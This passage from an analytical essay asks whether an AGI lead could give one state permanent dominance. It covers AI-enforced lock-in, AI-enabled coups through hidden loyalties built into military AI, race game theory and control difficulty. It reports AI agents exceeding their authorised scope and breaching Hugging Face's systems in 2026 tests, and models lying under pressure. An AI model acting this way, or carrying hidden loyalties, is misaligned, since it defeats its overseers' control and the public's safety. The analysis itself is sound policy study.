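If the first leader's economy starts out the same size as its main rival's and grows by 30 percent a year while the rival's grows by 3 percent, it will be 3.2 times as large after five years. Once the rival has equally good AI and grows just as fast, that ratio stops rising. A threefold lead in wealth would not make the rival obey, just as America's far greater wealth does not make Russia obey. The first leader might keep islands it had seized, allies it had won or sites it had occupied in space, but it would again be one great power among several.

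The second leader has to find every foreign project that could match its AI, then shut it down or put inspectors inside it. If turning better AI into usable military power takes three years, the leader has only two years left to do this. Rivals whose nuclear forces survive can refuse to shut down their projects or admit inspectors.

| | Matched after five years | Bars rivals within five years |
|---|---|---|
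| Use of the lead | Growth, sales, local victories | Inspecting or disabling rival projects |
| Position in year six | Richest of several powers | Only holder of advanced AI |
| What ends its dominance | Rivals catching up | A hidden project, loss of will, or collapse or change at home |

Enforcing the ban would also get harder over time. If algorithmic efficiency kept roughly tripling each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. Satellites can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips, but two chips could be hidden in almost any building. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly if the leader closed its rivals' laboratories, because past gains have depended on thousands of researchers running large experiments. The leader's own AI would also have improved, so a rival with ten-year-old technology might pose little threat, except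 in tasks for which old AI is good enough, such as designing a pathogen.

### How AI could keep a regime in place

Human governments get tired of enforcing bans, and later governments may not care about those bans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove these weaknesses. By AGI they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think it is feasible for an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance to keep it for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

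The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could instead store entire minds that understood its goals in detail, and run them whenever a hard case arose. Computers can preserve such data almost perfectly by storing several copies and, wherever they differ, using the value that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at some point in the data, the majority is wrong there about 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. The institution would keep the copies far apart so that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

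The regime would then replace the people it relied on with AI. Aschenbrenner worries about robot soldiers that can't refuse orders, and Finnveden and colleagues extend the idea to administration, energy and manufacturing. If AI did all this work, a general strike would not hurt the regime. Its opponents would have to attack it, and loyal AI systems could watch for that.

Watching everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting eight chips that together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. They cite estimates that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The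 regime could also watch less. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space it did not control.

AI systems also don't grow old, so the regime would have no succession crises. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so getting rid of the generals who might overthrow a ruler probably matters more than keeping the ruler alive.

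The AI systems themselves might change, since they have to keep learning in order to be useful. The institution could regularly reset them to a version it had tested. It could also ask fresh copies to judge important decisions, and give each copy the evidence in a different order to see whether they still agreed. Finnveden and colleagues add that a regime terrified of change could ban philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress, so that its AI never encountered an argument or situation it had not been tested on.

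The regime could last indefinitely without being perfectly stable from the start, provided its risk of falling kept declining quickly enough. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If it used its time in power to make itself safer, so that the annual risk started at 1 percent and halved every decade, it would have about an 82 percent chance of never falling. If the risk instead stopped declining at 0.01 percent a year, the regime would still have about a 75 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about 1 chance in 27,000 of lasting 100,000.

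### What could still bring it down

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve information and that a dominant one could suppress its opponents. They are less sure that its AI would keep the same values. Human values are hard to separate from what people know, and learning can change them. If the same is true of AI, resets and supervision would help, but Finnveden and colleagues say they can't identify and rule out every source of drift in its values.

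Majority voting corrects errors that affect one copy at a time, but copies of the same AI are likely to share blind spots. A hacker who found one such weakness could subvert the whole system at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one. A regime could reduce this danger by using several different kinds of AI, but they might then disagree about what the regime's goals require.

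The objection that unforeseen shocks could end the regime is the hardest to assess. Volcanoes and asteroids threaten people mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and machines with nuclear power or stored fuel could survive that. The worst shocks for the regime would be ones nobody had thought of, so it is hard to show that the annual risk would keep falling for thousands of years. For a government deciding policy today, though, a regime that lasted 300 years would be nearly as alarming as a permanent one.

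Internal splits are most dangerous before the system is complete. Until then, people command the army and run the data centres, and each faction knows that whoever writes the final instructions may shut out everyone else for good. That makes compromise harder than in ordinary politics, where the losers can try again. Finnveden and colleagues agree that reaching a compromise could be a larger obstacle than the cost. They suggest that AI could also help, because rivals could jointly design systems that enforce a compromise and that neither side could later corrupt.

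The biggest problem for the national-security claim is that the strongest version of the lock-in argument assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. The national-security claim instead involves one state imposing its will on the rest. If Russia or China still has a working nuclear arsenal, the leader's dominance is contested and the argument doesn't apply.

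A surviving follower could also use the same methods at home once it had AGI. Beijing and Washington might each build a regime that nobody could overthrow, and neither could remove the other. These methods preserve whatever distribution of power exists when states adopt them, so to gain a permanent advantage, a leader would have to subdue its rivals before they adopted them.

None of this shows how likely lock-in is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power are both fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely lasting effects, though he is not very confident that they will happen. He lists the two separately, but a single state would need both to make its dominance permanent.

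### Who would hold the advantage

The AI would take its orders from a particular group, which could be an elected government, a company's board, or a president and a few advisers. These groups would want different things, but people who write about American or Chinese dominance usually treat the country as one actor.

Forethought argues that whoever runs the first AGI project would by default decide whose instructions its AI follows, and therefore whose instructions later systems follow. After a large enough intelligence explosion, that group could become a de facto world government without planning to. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to gain such power, because its own government starts with far more power, can monitor it and can take it over. If a company did succeed, its AI would probably answer to the chief executive or to the largest shareholders. A chief executive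 who controlled the AI could outwit the board or ignore it.

State control leaves the danger that a small group could use AI to seize the state itself. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officers and officials with AI loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopted, and those systems could pass it on to the successors they helped design. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI good enough at strategy, hacking and weapons design to plan a takeover.

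All three routes avoid the usual obstacle to a coup, the need for many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. An AI unit designed to obey would have stormed it. However, as one reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented, plotters who rely on AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep that AI in check, so they may hand power to the AI instead.

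Some measures that would protect a national lead also make a coup easier. A secret project with a small, vetted staff leaks less to China, but it gives a few people exclusive access to the most dangerous systems. Davidson and colleagues propose giving several independent bodies access, checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, and training the systems to refuse to help with coups. With wider access, more people would know the secrets, which might shorten the lead.

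A policy can help a country win the AGI race and still be bad for its citizens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret crash programme raises the chance that the country wins from 40 to 60 percent, but also raises the chance that a small group captures its government if it wins from 10 to 50 percent. The chance that the country wins and keeps an accountable government then falls from 36 to 30 percent. Modern governments listen to their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. A government that got all of this from AI would have much less reason to listen.

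If the first AGI project might turn into a world government, Forethought thinks it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. It suggests giving each member a fixed, weighted vote, because with one vote per person, a country could seize power by multiplying its population quickly, for instance with digital citizens. Forethought labels the note as work in progress and says it covers only this scenario, not other reasons for or against such a project.

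The coalition's rules would also expire after a set number of years and then be renegotiated. Forethought cites Intelsat as a precedent, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40 percent. This precedent is encouraging, but satellites did not give the United States the power to ignore the other members. A country that physically controlled a superintelligence when the interim rules expired might see no reason to negotiate.

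A coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. Other countries could pressure a single leading state to share its model by threatening war or withholding parts it needs to make chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be much less vulnerable to this pressure. Forethought therefore wants the coalition to offer outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, so that they don't attack the project or take shortcuts on safety to beat it. Forethought does not explain what would make these assurances credible, and Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same weak point.

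### Living through a rival's lead

If permanence depends on barring rivals during a limited period, a country that is behind can aim to keep its independence through that period. Frelinger and Mueller propose something like this for the United States in their AGI Rideout strategy. The government would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change, but it would not try to win the race or slow AI down. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

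The strategy makes most sense if the expected first-mover advantage is large but temporary. A country that can withstand a rival's lead for five years doesn't need that lead itself, and has less reason to take risks with safety to get it. The strategy makes less sense if the gap keeps widening. Defences that work in the first year might be useless by the fourth, and RAND's own economic model contains many cases in which an early lead helps the leader get further ahead. Even then, resilience would make a rival's takeover slower and more expensive, which could give other countries time to help.

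Their RAND colleague Mazarr doubts there would be a sudden moment of danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one side impose absolute hegemony. He also thinks causes in biology and strategic decision-making interact in such complicated ways that even a hugely intelligent AI would not produce proportionate gains. He may be right about the small steps, but AI-driven research could pack so many of them into a few months that a rival only slightly behind in time would be far behind in capability.

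Mazarr's plan doesn't depend entirely on his forecast. He wants Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up in AI and closely monitoring each other's progress. Above all, he wants the United States to hide, spread out and defend its AI infrastructure, and to prepare society to keep working after an attack. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could escape retaliation. He would extend that principle beyond nuclear weapons, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation for a strike that AI had made possible. A country leading in AI would then find it much harder to shut down a rival's AI projects by force.

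Resilience may also help a country in ordinary competition. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats AI accidents as a normal consequence of using the technology and explores scenarios for how much they reduce its benefits. He finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. A country that adopted AI a little later but lost less to failures and attacks could overtake one that had hurried.

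A government following any of these plans would have to judge whether its rival's lead was temporary. Participants in the RAND exercises run by Predd and colleagues wanted the US government to be able to assess this quickly if AGI appeared. In the first year, the two leaders in the five-year example would look similar from outside, since both would be building data centres and growing fast. The leader that meant to keep its rivals from catching up would eventually have to demand inspections abroad, cut off other countries' chip supplies or build weapons to use against their nuclear forces. States also do some of these things for defensive or commercial reasons, so even a well-informed follower could mistake a leader that only wanted wealth for one seeking to dominate other countries.

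## Whether the claim assumes that the AI can be controlled

A state that used AI to hold down its rivals would dominate them only as long as the AI followed the state's orders (premise 7). If the state lost control of the AI, the advantage would belong to the AI.

A state could also lose its lead because it doubts that it can control its AI, even if the AI does no harm. A government that couldn't tell whether its system was trustworthy might refuse to connect it to weapons, factories or outside networks. Nobody would then have the advantage, even though the AI was capable of providing it.

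### What the main texts assume

Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI, and in *IIIc. Superalignment*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it unsolved but solvable. Developers steer current models largely by having people rate their answers and training the models to produce more of what the raters liked. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman AI wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, no rater would know whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers. An AI trained by trial and error to make money might also learn to lie and commit fraud, because both can be profitable, and to behave well only when people are watching.

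Aschenbrenner expects researchers to align AI in two stages. They would first align systems somewhat smarter than people, using AI assistants that point out suspicious work, tools that detect lying from a model's internal activity, and the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Millions of copies of those systems would then work out how to align their far more capable successors. He thinks there is "a pretty reasonable shot" that the first stage will mostly work. The second worries him much more, because an intelligence explosion could fit a decade of progress into less than a year, and the systems at the end of it probably wouldn't reason in readable English. People would also be relying on research by AI systems whose honesty they had not established. A flaw they missed in the first generation could corrupt the research meant to make the next one safe.

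*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies less on premise 7, because it argues that rivals have reason to sabotage a project whether or not its builder would keep control. A strategic monopoly would still depend on the premise. The paper calls making current AIs follow instructions a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear criteria for success. It calls steering a population of rapidly changing AIs during an intelligence recursion a "wicked" problem, in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Control is therefore most doubtful during the period when the leader is supposed to pull ahead.

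In RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, Sytsma assumes that AI is reliable, so his results apply only if premise 7 is true.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most direct argument against racing. They accept the assumptions that make a race attractive, without defending them, and argue that the same assumptions make it extremely dangerous.

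The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden or extremely rapid jump in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence as well. They also assume that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

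Under these assumptions, a rival may attack before the project succeeds. The builder would be safe if its rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the two would not be racing. The builder could try to hide the project, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

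A builder that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely control is to fail, but argue that the first assumption makes failure both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat its builder's. It would be more likely because the AI would have to outclass rival AIs as well as armies, which suggests extremely fast improvement. Researchers would have very little time to develop new control methods, and the old ones might stop working. Racing would also push governments to move people and chips from safety to capability. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, adds that military secrecy would prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard technical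 problems require.

Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend, by enabling the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

It is hard to dispute that losing control would be worse, but the argument that it would also be more likely depends on how fast the lead grows. A lead that grew over 20 years through trade and investment would leave much more time to work on control. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see such a lead coming and intervene, and that gradual gains would spread to other countries. Those are good objections to premises 1 and 2, but they don't show that the AI would be harder to control. Their argument about control therefore applies more to a sudden military advantage than to a slow economic one.

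Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could prevent a race.

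Another of their examples shows how a government could rationally build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it and expects a 90 percent chance of keeping control. If it stops, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would build it, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than 20 percent, even though that means a 10 percent risk to the survival of humanity. An agreement would change this decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

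It is uncertain whether inspections could achieve that. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. In 2026, however, the most advanced systems come from companies that build AI for ordinary customers, so a civilian project may also be a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make an agreement harder to monitor.

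### Partial control and spending the lead

Supporters of a race can answer that a state may not need complete control. Aschenbrenner wants several layers of defence so that an alignment failure would not be catastrophic. Developers would keep the AI off outside networks, monitor it with weaker but more trusted models, and remove biology and chemistry from its training data so that it knew less about making biological and chemical weapons. The armed forces could use the superintelligence only for isolated research and deploy its inventions, such as simpler autonomous weapons, instead of the AI itself.

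This could be enough for premise 7, because people can often check a design they could not have produced. But Aschenbrenner admits that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security scheme. He also expects circumstances to force states to deploy these systems in less controlled settings fairly quickly. A state that insisted on isolation and careful checks would field new weapons more slowly and might lose part of its lead to a less cautious rival. The state could instead stop at AI only somewhat smarter than people, which should be easier to control, but it would have a smaller advantage.

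A state with a long lead also has time to be careful. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing, or by moving chips from making AI more capable to making it safe. For a six-month pause, he assumes a lead of about two years, but China is only about four to nine months behind. If China kept going, such a pause would reduce a seven-month lead to one month and turn a four-month lead into a two-month lag.

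The leader would also have to recognise when to pause. Aschenbrenner imagines researchers who catch an AI misbehaving in a test and adjust its training until the measurements look good, without really understanding what has changed. At the same moment, they learn that China has stolen the model and started its own intelligence explosion. A longer lead would give them more time to investigate. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, it would also give China a stronger reason to attack, so even a state that meant to use its lead for safety might not get the time.

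The other common reply is that a rival's uncontrolled system would be no better than one's own. If China would build superintelligence anyway, and with less care, American restraint might change only who lost control of it. This is a serious reason to doubt unilateral restraint, but whether it justifies racing depends on how much racing would reduce safety.

### When racing pays

Suppose two evenly matched states are building superintelligence. If neither races, each has a 50 percent chance of being first, and whichever is first has an 80 percent chance of keeping control of it. If one state races, its chance of being first rises to 80 percent, but the chance of keeping control falls to 50 percent for both, because the other has to hurry as well. The table also shows what happens if racing lowers the chance of keeping control by less, and if the state that races starts out behind or ahead.

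| The state's position and choice | First | Winner keeps control | State wins with control | Rival wins with control | Control lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, holds back | 50% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Even, races | 80% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Even, races at less cost to safety | 80% | 70% | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Behind, holds back | 20% | 80% | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| Behind, races | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
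| Ahead, holds back | 80% | 80% | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Ahead, races | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

In the first two rows, the state's chance of a controlled win is 40 percent whether or not it races. Racing only shifts 30 percentage points of probability from a controlled win by the rival to a loss of control. It therefore makes sense only if the state would rather have nobody in control of superintelligence than have its rival in control.

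If racing reduces safety less, it can be worthwhile for a government with more moderate preferences. If a state values its own controlled win at 100 points and a loss of control at zero, racing is worthwhile in the third row when the state values a controlled win by its rival at less than about 62 points. For the state that starts behind, the threshold is about 23 points. A state that starts well ahead reduces its own chance of a controlled win by racing, so it should race only if it considers the rival's victory much worse than losing control of superintelligence. This weakens American calls to race, since the United States is ahead.

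To test the reply about a careless rival with the same numbers, suppose the rival is certain to lose control if it gets there first. In the evenly matched case, the total chance that someone loses control is 60 percent whether or not the state races. Racing makes the rival less likely to be first, but the added danger from the state's own project cancels that benefit. If racing cuts the state's chance of keeping control only to 70 percent, the total risk falls from 60 to 44 percent. So even against an extremely careless rival, racing is justified only if the state can race without giving up much of its own safety.

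The rival can also race. Suppose the state values a rival's win at 50 points if the rival keeps control of its AI, and the winner has a 50 percent chance of keeping control if either side races. The state then expects 60 points if both hold back, 45 if it races alone, 37.5 if both race, and 30 if only its rival races. This is a trust dilemma, and the state should hold back if it is more than 33 percent sure that its rival will. If the rival's win is worth only 10 points, the state has to be about 82 percent sure. Weak inspections may therefore be enough to prevent a race between governments that could accept each other's success, but not between governments that consider the other's victory almost as bad as losing control.

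### RAND's model of the decision to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in their model of the race. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and great-power conflict. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below 50 percent, of being first. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*, compared with both keeping to the baseline.

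For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 60 and *x* be 20 percent, so that accelerating alone gains 12. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up with 70 when they could have had 80. If *c* is 15, neither gains by accelerating alone, and both can stay at 80. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will do so and end up with 65. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

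Katzke and Futerman use restraint to mean not building superintelligence, whereas in RAND's model somebody always builds AGI and restraint only makes it safer. Abraham and colleagues also treat *c* as independent of the prize, so a larger first-mover advantage always makes acceleration more attractive. *The Manhattan Trap*, however, suggests that the danger grows with the prize. If *c* were always a quarter of the gap between *A* and *B*, multiplying the gap by ten would also multiply *c* by ten, and the size of the prize would not affect which kind of game the countries were playing. Abraham and colleagues leave this possible link between the prize and *c* for future work.

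They also model a race over many rounds in which AGI may or may not arrive. Until it does, countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI, and these returns can make restraint worthwhile even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with *c* at 10, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round and both countries have committed to one pace. Restraint is then stable if keeping to the baseline together earns a country about 0.2 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 80 percent, the difference has to be more than 8 points. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seemed distant.

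All these results assume that both governments see the same risks. If one thinks *c* is 15 and the other thinks it is zero, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, so the first will do better by accelerating too. Evidence about control matters partly because it could bring the two estimates closer.

### How well developers controlled their AI in 2026

Developers have tended to judge current systems fairly safe, and METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Alignment can be unsolved even so, because people can still check much of what these models do, and the hard part is controlling systems whose work they can't check.

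More capable models have not always been better behaved. In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a test of honesty called MASK. The test took each model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then pressured the model to give a false answer. Larger models gave more accurate answers to the neutral questions but were not more honest under pressure, and none of the 30 models stayed honest more than half the time. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence about models in 2026. But the result is still a good reason not to assume that honesty will improve automatically as AI becomes more capable.

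In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Aschenbrenner had complained in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly trade-offs for safety, and shelving the release was such a trade-off. OpenAI kept developing its models, though, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

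Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that AI agents also took unauthorised actions during tests earlier in the year, and that in one case agents using an OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

These failures show that leading developers can't yet guarantee that capable agents will stay within their limits, even in tests. They don't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own, or that a superintelligence would try to take power. An agent can exceed its instructions because it pursues an assigned task too single-mindedly. The developers found these problems while people could still understand what the agents had done, so their success doesn't show that they could control a superintelligence. Premise 7 remains untested for the kind of AI that most versions of the claim require.

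### Amodei's call to slow down and the responses

In 2024 Dario Amodei wanted democracies to turn a temporary lead into lasting superiority. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which, according to Mint, he wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He attributed his change of position to AI's growing ability to develop better AI and to the breach at Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI could be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Amodei heads a company with unusual access to evidence, but his forecast is much more specific than the public record can support.

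Amodei wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, though Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* notes that he did not ask them to stop training models. His proposal included safety standards coordinated among democratic governments and negotiations with China. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety, and the restrictions would limit how far China could catch up in the meantime.

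Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call, although they are among Amodei's main competitors. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the call was a bid for rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. According to The Straits Times, he added that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that all of them faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if its competitors are not. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that affected whole countries, so with liability alone, companies would still take too much risk.

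Trump rejected the slowdown partly because he wanted to stay ahead of China and partly because he did not believe in the danger. He called the concerns "a hoax" and said that "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips for the race, also considers the risks overblown. In RAND's model, Trump thinks *c* is close to zero. Better inspections would not persuade a leader with that belief to hold back, because he would want to accelerate even if he knew that China was not. Some members of Congress were more worried. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the committee overseeing the Commerce Department, discussed legislation on "catastrophic risks" from AI.

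Trump rejected Amodei's plan as a gift to China, while Chinese state media rejected it as an American attempt at containment. The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality, and China's Foreign Ministry called for cooperation and rejected attempts to curb the country's technological development. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt. Beijing's objection has some force, because the plan's restrictions would help the United States stay ahead while both countries slowed down. Dropping them might make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, but it would leave Washington with a smaller lead to use for safety work.
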